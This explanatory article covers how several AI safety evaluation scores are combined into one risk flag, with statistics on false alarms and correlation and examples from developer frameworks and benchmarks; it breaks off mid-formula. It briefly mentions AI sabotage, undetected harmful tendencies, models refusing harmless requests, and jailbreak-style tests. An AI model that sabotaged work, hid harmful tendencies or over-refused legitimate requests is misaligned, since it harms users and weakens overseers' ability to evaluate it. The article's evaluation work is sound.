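# Combining several evaluation scores into one risk flag: any-threshold rules, averages and correlations

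## What does it mean to turn several evaluation scores into one risk flag?

An AI system such as a large language model usually goes through several safety evaluations before release. Each evaluation produces a score, and someone has to decide from all the scores whether to treat the system as risky. The simplest rules are to flag the system when any one score is too high, or when the average is too high. The two rules can disagree on the same results. Doctors face the same choice when they have several test results for one patient, as do engineers with several sensor reports about one signal, and much of the mathematics and vocabulary comes from those two fields.

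### Evaluations, scores, thresholds and outcomes

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". Each task, such as a multiple-choice question, is a test item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. An evaluation score summarizes all of a system's trials in one number, such as the share of hacking exercises it completed. Here a higher score always means more risk. Many published safety scores use the opposite scale, so they are reversed below.

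A threshold is the score at which people start treating a result as dangerous. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want experts to agree on thresholds while they design an evaluation, so that nobody argues about them once the results are in. In their worked example, a decision maker fears that software developers employed at power plants or similar sites could use an AI system to attack those sites. The threshold is reached if the system produces code that spreads through a network and does damage in 10% of attempts. They warn that a test that misses a dangerous capability may lead to the release of a harmful system, while an overly strict test needlessly restricts a useful one and may leave the evaluation with less credibility by the time a real danger appears.

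The outcome is the harm that people observe after release, which evaluations measure only indirectly. As Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out, nobody carries out a biological attack to test for biological risk, so testers measure something intermediate, such as whether the system gives accurate information or shortens the time a person needs to make a plan.

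A system gets several evaluations partly because AI could cause several kinds of harm. A system that is no help with chemistry may still be good at breaking into computers. A single harm can also require several tests. In CSET's example, AI could help a non-expert make a bioweapon by writing sound laboratory protocols or by improving a bad actor's planning, and each ability needs its own measure. Gekker and colleagues also recommend deliberately overlapping evaluations, because capable models sometimes fail an evaluation, and weaker ones sometimes succeed, for reasons that look random.

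How to interpret a high score depends on whether the other scores concern the same harm. Suppose one of four scores is high and the other three are low. If all four come from tests of the same harm, the low scores are some reason to suspect that the high one was a fluke. They offer no such reassurance if each score concerns a different harm.

### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose that a system has n evaluation scores, s₁ to sₙ. The any-threshold rule gives each evaluation its own threshold, t₁ to tₙ, and flags the system if at least one score reaches its threshold:

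flag if sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one i

This rule is a logical "or", and medicine has several names for it. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and colleagues, 2025) lists the "any heuristic", the "believe-the-positive rule" and the "disjunctive positivity criterion". *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* adds "Any+".

The averaged score adds the scores up, each with a weight, and compares the sum with one threshold T. The weights sum to 1, and in an ordinary mean each of them is 1/n:

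flag if w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ T

Between these stands the k-of-n rule, which counts how many scores reach their thresholds and flags the system if the count is at least k:

flag if (number of i with sᵢ ≥ tᵢ) ≥ k

If a system is flagged when at least k of its n scores reach their thresholds, k = 1 gives the any-threshold rule and k = n gives the "and" rule, which requires every score to reach its threshold. With four evaluations, a strict majority means k = 3. Engineers use the same family of rules to pool yes-or-no reports from sensors. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that the counting takes almost no computation, but choosing k to achieve a given false-alarm rate requires statistical knowledge of the sensors or a set of validation data. They add that k has to change when some reports are missing. It also has to change when a system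 has gone through only three of its four evaluations, because requiring two out of three is different from requiring two out of four.

Scores must be on a common scale before they can be averaged. For example, a success rate and a number of hours saved must first be converted, and the conversion acts as an additional set of weights, even if nobody intended it to. The any-threshold and k-of-n rules avoid this problem because they use only whether each score reaches its threshold. They ignore how far a score is from the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.80 and 0.99 count the same.

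### Three systems, two verdicts

This example uses three invented systems and four evaluations, each scored between 0 and 1. The any-threshold rule has a threshold of 0.8 for every evaluation, and the average has a threshold of 0.4.

| System | Four scores | Mean | Any score ≥ 0.8? | Mean ≥ 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | Flag | No flag |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | No flag | Flag |
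| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.20 | No flag | No flag |

The rules give the same result only for C. The averaging rule doesn't flag System A because its three low scores offset the high one. This offsetting is called compensation. Even if A's first score were the maximum, 1.0, its mean would be only 0.325, so with the other three scores at 0.1, no result on the first evaluation could trigger the flag. Unequal weights can change that, but whoever sets them has to know beforehand which evaluation deserves more weight. If the first evaluation carries half the weight and the others share the rest equally, A's average rises to 0.50, which triggers the flag.

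*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, contains a short proof that no choice of positive weights prevents low scores elsewhere from offsetting a high score on a critical evaluation. Restated in terms of risk, the proof starts with a system that scores 1 on the critical evaluation and 0 on all the others, so its average equals the critical evaluation's weight. A second system with the same score on every evaluation, above that weight but below 1, gets a higher average even though it is safer on the critical evaluation. With four equal weights, for example, the first system averages 0.25, so a system that scores 0.3 on everything ranks as riskier. The proof shows that such pairs of systems are possible but does not establish how often they occur in practice. The paper concludes that an average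 should not by itself certify that a system meets a safety limit, though it may rank the systems that have already met it.

The any-threshold rule also has a blind spot, because it would pass a system that scored 0.79 on all four evaluations, even though that system's mean is more than twice system A's. Whether that is worse than missing system A depends on what the evaluations measure. If they measure four separate harms, letting low scores offset a high one looks like a defect, because skill at one kind of attack is just as dangerous when the system is bad at the others. If they are four imperfect tests of one harm, it is close to what one would want, because their errors can partly cancel in the average.

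### What a correlation adds

The example doesn't show whether A or B was the dangerous one, because it contains no outcomes. If outcomes are available for a number of systems, we can examine each evaluation separately using its per-measure correlation, which is the correlation across systems between that evaluation's score and the outcome. It is positive if systems with higher scores tend to cause harm later, and near zero if there is no linear trend. *Validity*, a textbook chapter by the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a concept such as "dangerous capability" as one point in a web of relationships that connects it to its measures and to the later outcomes it should predict. A per-measure correlation is evidence about whether one of those measures does predict the outcome.

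A correlation describes a group of systems and has no threshold, so it doesn't flag any particular system. If every system's score on the first evaluation rose by 0.1, the correlation with harm would not change, but a system that had scored 0.75 would now cross a threshold of 0.8. A strong correlation is a reason to keep an evaluation or give it more weight in an average, but the evaluator still has to choose a rule and a threshold.

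### Four numbers for judging a flag

To judge a rule as a whole, one compares its flags with the outcomes. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 systems.

| | Later causes harm | Causes no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all systems that go on to cause harm, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The detection rate, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of those harmful systems that the rule flags, here 80 in 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless systems that the rule flags, here 90 in 900, or 10%. The medical term specificity means one minus the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is 80 in 170, or 47%.

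People easily mistake that last figure for the detection rate, and it behaves quite differently. Böttcher and colleagues give the formula, which with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate reads:

share of flags that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

If only 1% of systems are harmful, the same rule, with d = 80% and f = 10%, flags 8 harmful systems and 99 harmless ones out of 1,000, so about 7% of its flags are right. The rule is no worse than before, but harmful systems are now rarer, so false alarms from the large harmless group far outnumber correct flags.

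### Why the false-alarm rates must match

A rule that flags every system has a detection rate of 100%, so a high detection rate means little unless we also know how many false alarms the rule raises. Any comparison between rules has to include both.

Suppose two tests each detect 80% of harmful systems and each raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent (real evaluations often share errors, which changes the numbers). Flagging a system when either test is positive raises the detection rate to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% and the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Requiring both to be positive lowers the detection rate to 64% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, which credits the statistician Pepe, the "either" rule raises both rates whether or not the errors are independent,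 and its false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two tests' rates.

These figures alone can't show whether 96% detection with 19% false alarms is better than 80% with 10%, because the first rule is also more likely to flag anything. One remedy is to set both rules to the same false-alarm rate and then compare their detection rates. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016), an engineering paper, describes the standard Neyman-Pearson procedure, which fixes the false-alarm rate of the combined verdict first and then sets the threshold to meet it. A rule's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.

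Counting rules make this awkward because their false-alarm rates change in steps. With the two tests above, "either" gives 19% false alarms, "both" gives 1%, and no count gives a rate in between. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) compares several rules at a false-alarm rate of 1% and fills such gaps by randomly giving a borderline count a positive verdict some of the time. For the two tests, this means flagging every system on which both are positive and tossing a coin when only one is. The false-alarm rate is then 1% plus half of 18%, or 10%, and the detection rate is 64% plus half of 32%, or 80%. These rates are the same as for one test alone, so the apparent gain from 80% to 96% disappears.

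Rather than decide a release by coin toss, a regulator would probably adjust the thresholds on the scores. How many harmful systems are still detected would then depend on how the scores of harmful and harmless systems are distributed. The results for systems A, B and C also depend on the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.4, which were arbitrary. Lowering the threshold on the average from 0.4 to 0.3 would flag A too, along with any harmless systems whose means are between 0.3 and 0.4.

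### A flag for a system and a flag for a response

Research on a different problem, whether to block a single prompt, answer or conversation, also uses the terms "risk score" and "flag". *SRD-GUARD* (2026), a method for exposing hidden intent in prompts, has several language models score a prompt from 0 to 10 and combines their scores into a joint risk score. *SciHazard* (2026) scores a single response to a dangerous scientific question. It multiplies the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, by a factor for how usable and how new the information is, and then by 0 if the model refused or 1 if it did not. A refusal therefore makes the score 0 regardless of the other values, which would not happen with an average or an any-threshold rule.

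Evidence from this kind of work does not automatically apply to verdicts on whole systems. *DataShield* (2026) tries three ways of combining risk scores from several models: the maximum (similar to the any-threshold rule), the minimum and the mean. Using the mean led to the lowest harm scores on all four models in the comparison. But the method sorted single examples of training data, and the different models all scored the same example. Their scores were therefore several tests of one thing, which is where averaging helps most.

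A filter also judges far more cases than a release rule does. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% stops 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. A release rule with the same rate, applied to fifty harmless systems a year, raises a false alarm about once every two years.

A system's score on an evaluation is itself built from scores of single responses. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) grades 18 models on items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test items). Each model receives each item in several reworded forms and in a simulated workplace scenario. The paper then summarises the responses in one of two ways, either averaging all of them or taking the worst response to each item and averaging those across items. On a 100-point scale, reversed so that higher means riskier, the worst-case figure exceeds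 the average by between 14.8 and 36.6 points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average risk, 27.6 and 27.7, but their worst-case figures are 64.2 and 49.7. The choice between the worst case and the average may therefore already have shaped each evaluation score before anyone combines several of them into a flag.

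## Which rules do AI developers, regulators and benchmark makers use?

The large AI developers publish documents describing how they will recognise a dangerous system and what they will do about it. These documents treat each kind of harm separately, so a system's weakness at chemistry does not offset its skill at hacking. People weigh the test results for each kind of harm and argue for a verdict. The makers of public safety rankings want one number per system, and the two rankings discussed below get it by averaging.

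### Anthropic's thresholds

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four situations that call for stronger protection. An AI system could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, or help a well-funded team develop new ones. It could be in a position to sabotage important work because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access, or it could automate or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. Each situation has its own protective measures, and a system needs to fit only one description to call for them, so the policy uses an any-threshold rule across harms.

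A developer that assesses each harm separately can also see which protections to add. Anthropic released one model in two forms in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes the version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, as having extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A high average across all the tests would not have shown which areas needed those safeguards.

No test score corresponds exactly to the four written descriptions. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a system has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. The policy therefore leaves the combination of scores within one kind of harm to judgement.

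Anthropic tried to be more exact in earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first included a sixfold safety margin, meant to catch a dangerous capability before further scaling produced it. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. It could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. By May 2025, the policy allowed deployment under existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, with no number to define that distance.

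The threshold for automated AI research is the most precise of the current four, and it mixes "or" with "and":

threshold met if P or (Q₁ and Q₂ and R)

P means that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Q₁ means that AI progress is at least twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and Q₂ means that it is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without such help. R means that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The rule is met if P holds, or if Q₁, Q₂ and R all hold. Anthropic may also rely on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

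The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons contains a different kind of "and", because a system must enable a team to complete the whole process, from design through testing to deployment, without one of the few specialists the team would otherwise need. If each of four evaluations covered one necessary step, a high score on one would not show that the system meets the threshold. Under this k-of-n rule with k = n, a low score on one step could be enough to reject the flag, unless the team could manage that step without the system.

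### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold, and reaching either one in a single area is enough to require safeguards. Within an area, OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for its automated tests, and a score above one suggests that the system may have the capability being tested. An internal advisory group then considers the evidence and can ask for deeper investigation before it recommends a verdict.

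Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) uses early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds. The thresholds are set so that a system should reach them before it has the dangerous capability. An alert leads to a broader assessment of the risk.

At both companies, one high score can trigger a closer review without deciding the outcome. Suppose the tests send 90% of harmful systems and 30% of harmless ones to review, and the reviewers flag 90% of the harmful systems they see and 20% of the harmless ones. Together, the two stages detect 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful systems and wrongly flag 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of harmless ones. The reviewers remove most of the false alarms, but they cannot catch the 10% of harmful systems that the tests miss.

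The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks but, as Emmerson and colleagues note, does not specify which technical evaluations give meaningful evidence about them. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out some of the procedure. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A company that signs must set criteria for each risk, such as measurable tiers of capability, and may proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

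Because every risk has to be acceptable, one unacceptable risk is enough to stop a release. The condition on overall risk could also stop a system like B in the earlier example, which scored 0.5 on everything and reached no threshold. However, the Code has no formula for overall risk, so each company decides how to combine several moderate risks.

### Ruling a danger out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Under this wording, the company has to show that the danger is absent, and until it does, it acts as if the danger may be present.

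If a developer counts risk as low only when a system passes every test, its rule is equivalent to the any-threshold rule as long as every test gives a clear result. The two rules can give different answers when a result is unclear. For example, if three of four tests give low scores and software faults invalidate the fourth, the any-threshold rule raises no flag because no score has reached its threshold. A developer who must rule the danger out would flag the system, or at least repeat the test.

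"Ruling out" a harm can also lead to the opposite rule, which raises a flag only when a model scores high on every test. This rule follows if each test covers a step that an attacker needs, because failure on any one step may then rule the harm out. The rule a developer uses depends on whether it treats a single low score as proof of safety or as only one of several conditions for it.

Ruling out a danger gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but called the assessment "more subjective than we would like". It had already made part of its response independent of that decision by promising a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing two models is easier than judging whether one has crossed a threshold, and the report is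 due even if that judgement is wrong.

### How Anthropic settled a mixed result

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as its second author, compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. In the first, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the second, a filing with the US financial regulator, Anthropic wrote that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

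Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The system card concerns one model, which did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, so condition P failed. The filing concerns the pace of progress across models, and on that route it is enough for the company to expect a doubling. The policy joins the two routes with "or", so the verdict was positive even though P failed. If the policy had required both, the same evidence would have led to a negative verdict.

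The evidence on pace was close to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had examined an earlier Anthropic report on the models of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

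An example in Anthropic's policy shows how small the gap is between 1.97 and 2 times the normal rate. If the normal rate is a ninefold gain in a year, twice that rate is two years' gain in one, or 9² = 81-fold. At 1.97 times the normal rate, the gain is 9^1.97, or about 76-fold. Few measurements of research progress are likely to separate 76 from 81 reliably, so judging whether the rate has doubled depends on how one interprets uncertain evidence.

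For other dangers, Anthropic combines many claims into an argument. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe harmful tendencies that appear in many situations and that nobody has noticed. It supports this claim with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the current ones. Each line of evidence alone makes the danger only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

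Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger initially has a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each line of evidence halves the odds. Four independent lines reduce the odds to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption about how such tendencies would appear, they provide little more evidence than one line would, and the probability is still around 11%. Like an average, this kind of argument allows reassuring evidence to outweigh a worrying result, which the any-threshold rule does not.

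### What outsiders can check

Developers usually decide internally which benchmarks to use and how to combine them, a practice Emmerson and colleagues object to. A reader of a company report may therefore see the scores and the verdict but not know which score mattered or what result would have changed the decision.

METR had unusual access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still found no simple way to reach a verdict from the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it.

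Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the redactions do make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post.

Anthropic also concedes part of the criticism in its policy, acknowledging that while leaving the method open gives a developer flexibility, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation, with voluntary outside review in the meantime.

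Outside review would help guard against a badly argued verdict, but it does less for readers who want to know the rule. Secrecy is also a weaker reason to withhold the rule, because a company could reveal that one high score on a cybersecurity test is enough for a flag without revealing anything about how it trains its models. It might still hesitate, because developers could aim to score just below a published threshold.

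### Two rankings that average

HELM Safety, which researchers at Stanford University released in November 2024, ranks models by their mean score on five benchmarks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, describe the benchmarks, which together cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception:

- BBQ contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions that test for social bias.
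- SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 plainly unsafe requests.
- HarmBench contains 321 unsafe prompts and tests how well attempts to get around a model's safeguards work.
- AnthropicRedTeam contains 38,961 attacks by people trying to provoke harmful replies.
- XSTest contains 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and also tests whether a model refuses harmless requests.

Giving each benchmark a fifth of the weight keeps the large ones from dominating the average. If every listed item counted equally instead, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam would make up more than 99% of it. The harms are still weighted unequally, because violence appears in four of the five benchmarks, discrimination in three, and each of the other harms in two. XSTest also adds excessive caution to the average, so a model can lose points for refusing a harmless question as well as for answering a dangerous one. As with any mean, four good scores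 can hide a bad one.

Averaging five benchmarks requires a result for each one. Kaiyom and colleagues evaluated 24 models and checked which of the five tests already had results reported by the models' developers or the tests' makers. They found none for just over half of the models in their list, and no model had full, current results on more than three tests. Anyone who averaged only the published results would have been comparing models on different sets of tests. For HELM Safety, Kaiyom and colleagues filled these gaps by running every test themselves.

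The average and worst-case figures in the previous section come from the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built around the four risks in the EU Code. Both figures use a model's responses to five altered versions of each test item and exclude the original wording, which models may have seen in training.

Suppose a model answers two items five times each, and each response gets a risk score from 0 to 100, where higher is riskier. It scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100 on the first item and 20 every time on the second. The average view takes the mean of all ten scores, which is 20. The worst-case view averages the highest score from each item, 100 and 20, which gives 60, so a low-risk item can still partly offset a high-risk one. An any-threshold rule applied directly to the responses would flag the model for the single 100.

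The worst-case view is also more sensitive to faulty test items. In a blind check, 83% of the sampled alterations preserved the harm that the original item tested. An alteration that changed the meaning contributes a fifth of an item's result in the average view, but it can determine the whole result in the worst-case view.

A further average combines the four risk categories. Reversed so that higher means riskier, the dashboard's overview gives these figures for two developers:

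| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 34.6 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 58.6 | 40.4 |
| Z.ai | 37.2 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 51.9 | 40.7 |

The overall figures in the last column are nearly equal, so they don't show how an any-threshold rule would treat xAI and Z.ai. With a limit of 55, the rule would flag xAI because of manipulation and pass Z.ai. With a limit of 50, it would flag both.

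Users can also let a model's general ability affect its rating. On the dashboard's original scale, where higher means safer, the formula is:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a separate capability index, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula is a geometric mean, which multiplies its components instead of adding them. With w = 0.5 and safety and capability scores of 10, the result is √(10 × 90) = 30, whereas an ordinary mean of 10 and 90 would be 50. A weak model therefore gets less credit for its weakness than an ordinary mean would give it, and a safety score of zero gives a total of zero for any w below 1.

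Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard. Twenty felt they understood whether a higher or lower score was better, but only ten felt they understood what the score does not represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, but they suggest that people can easily overinterpret an average even when they know which direction is better.

### A medical jury that uses both rules

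*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses an any-threshold rule for the verdict and keeps a weighted average for information only. Five language models score each answer to a medical question from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. The method labels an answer "Critical" if the median of the five scores for any kind of harm is 0.4 or higher.

The median of five scores reaches 0.4 exactly when at least three jurors give 0.4 or more. The verdict therefore applies two rules from the previous section in turn, first three of five among jurors and then one of seven among harms. This means the other jurors can outvote one juror's unusual score, but a low score for one kind of harm never cancels a high score for another.

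The models on the jury often scored particular harms differently from one another. For example, Gemma3-27B scored social harm at about twice the jury's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored false or incomplete medical information at only 0.4 times the average. A remaining weakness is that Ministral-14B both wrote the answers and helped score them.

The weighted average gives false or incomplete information a weight of 0.25, social harm 0.20, and the other five between 0.05 and 0.15. An answer that scores 0.4 for false information and 0 for everything else is Critical, but its weighted average is 0.10. An average can't exceed its highest score, so with the same limit of 0.4 it could not flag any answer that the any-threshold rule missed. The weights are the designers' judgement, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa recommend that doctors and medical ethicists check them before anyone uses them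 in practice.

The rule marked 13.4% of a single model's answers as Critical on one set of exam questions, 9.0% on another and 2.9% on a set of biomedical research questions. To turn these results into a flag for the model itself, someone would still have to decide which questions matter and how many Critical answers are too many.

### What the scores leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. With a pass/fail score, a mildly rude reply and usable instructions for an attack can each count as one failure. Rules that combine the scores afterwards, whether by averaging them or taking the highest, cannot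 recover that difference in severity.

Their other main complaint is about proxies, measurements that stand in for the harm itself. Many benchmarks measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but refusing a request in a test is not the same as preventing an injury in the world. They also note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

Yu and colleagues propose a partial correction, which is to multiply the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The last column below follows from their formula and inputs:

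| Kind of request | Not refused in the test | Share of real requests | Expected unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The paper gives figures of about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which do not match its own formula. The general point still holds, because test results that differ by a factor of nine turn into expected frequencies that differ by a factor of about 800. The order also changes, since violence has the worst test result but unrefused requests for sexual content are more common. These frequencies don't measure severity. One answered request about a weapon could matter more than thousands about something milder, so the review also recommends estimating how bad each kind of failure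 would be and combining that with its likelihood.

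## How do noise and correlation between evaluations change the number of false alarms?

A harmless system can get a high score by chance, and each added evaluation is another opportunity for that to happen. False alarms therefore become more common under the any-threshold rule as a developer adds evaluations. If the scores are averaged instead, a single chance high score matters less as the number of evaluations grows. The size of both effects depends on whether the evaluations tend to err together.

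### How false alarms add up

Suppose that every evaluation has the same false-alarm rate, a. A harmless system then stays below any one threshold with probability 1 − a. If the n evaluations are independent, it stays below all n thresholds with probability (1 − a)^n, because the separate probabilities multiply. In every other case the any-threshold rule raises a false alarm:

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a)^n

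With a = 5% and six evaluations, this is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5%. With twenty it is 64%, so the rule would flag most harmless systems even though each evaluation alone wrongly flags only one in twenty. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false alarm in a group of tests the family-wise error rate.

To bring the overall rate back down to some value A, one can solve the formula for a:

a = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/n)

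For six evaluations and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the Šidák correction allows each evaluation a false-alarm rate of 0.85%. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall rate by the number of evaluations, which gives 0.83%. It is slightly stricter but keeps the overall rate at or below 5% however the evaluations depend on one another.

Turning a false-alarm rate into a threshold requires knowing how the scores of harmless systems are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the threshold can be expressed as a number of standard deviations above their mean:

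| Evaluations | Overall false-alarm rate at 5% each | Rate per evaluation for 5% overall | Threshold before correction | Threshold after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.5% | 1.64 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 26.5% | 0.85% | 1.64 | 2.39 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% | 1.64 | 2.80 |

If harmless systems score 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 0.15, going from one evaluation to six raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.66. Real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, in which case 0.66 would be too low. The formula for combining the rates assumes only that the evaluations are independent, so it works for any distribution of scores.

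The evaluations need not share the 5% equally. A developer most worried about biological weapons could allow the biological evaluation a false-alarm rate of 3%, which leaves about 0.42% for each of the other five. The biological threshold would then be lower than the others, which would make the flag more sensitive to that danger.

Raising thresholds also lets more harmful systems pass. This is especially a problem when the threshold represents a specific level of danger. In the example from Gekker and colleagues, experts chose a threshold of damage in 10% of attempts because they considered that level dangerous. Adding five unrelated tests doesn't make a system at that level less dangerous. In such a case, it makes more sense to reduce the noise in each evaluation than to move the threshold.

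### Evaluations that err together

Real evaluations are rarely independent. If one language model grades the answers in all six and tends to score harmless technical detail as dangerous advice, all six scores rise together. General ability can have the same effect, because a capable but harmless system may do well on every test of dangerous skills. The number of false alarms depends on this correlation between harmless systems' scores on different evaluations, which is distinct from the per-measure correlation between one evaluation and the outcome.

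A simple model splits each score into a part that all the evaluations share and a part that belongs to one evaluation alone:

sᵢ = √r · c + √(1 − r) · eᵢ

Here c is the common factor, which has one value for each system, and eᵢ is the separate noise of evaluation i. All of them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots give each score a standard deviation of 1 and make the correlation between any two scores equal to r.

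Once c is fixed, only the separate noise remains, so the probabilities multiply as before. With r = 0.5 and the uncorrected threshold of 1.64, the chance of a false alarm depends heavily on c:

| Common factor c | One evaluation reaches its threshold | At least one of six does |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 44% |
| 2 | 37% | 94% |

The overall rate is an average over all values of c, in which common values count for more than rare ones. With t for the threshold, it is:

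false-alarm rate = 1 − ∫ φ(c) · [Φ((t − √r · c) / √(1 − r))]^n dc

Here φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c, Φ(x) is the share of the normal distribution below x, and the integral runs over all values of c. For six evaluations that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate falls from 26.5% at r = 0 to about 19% at r = 0.5, about 13% at r = 0.8 and 5% at r = 1.

Correlation reduces false alarms, even when each evaluation is as error-prone as before, because the false high scores fall on fewer systems. If six evaluations with a 5% false alarm rate each are run on 1,000 harmless systems, they produce about 300 false high scores, whatever the correlation. Without correlation, those scores are spread over 265 systems, most of which have only one. At r = 0.5 they fall on about 186 systems, and at r = 1 on 50, each of which scores too high on all six evaluations.

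Correlation reduces the number of false alarms because correlated evaluations partly repeat each other. At r = 1, the last five evaluations add no information to the first, so they add no false alarms and can't reveal a danger that it missed. At r = 0.5, the six evaluations raise about as many false alarms as four independent ones would.

### What correlation does to an average

Correlation has the opposite effect on an average. If each of n scores has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their mean is:

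variance of the mean = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

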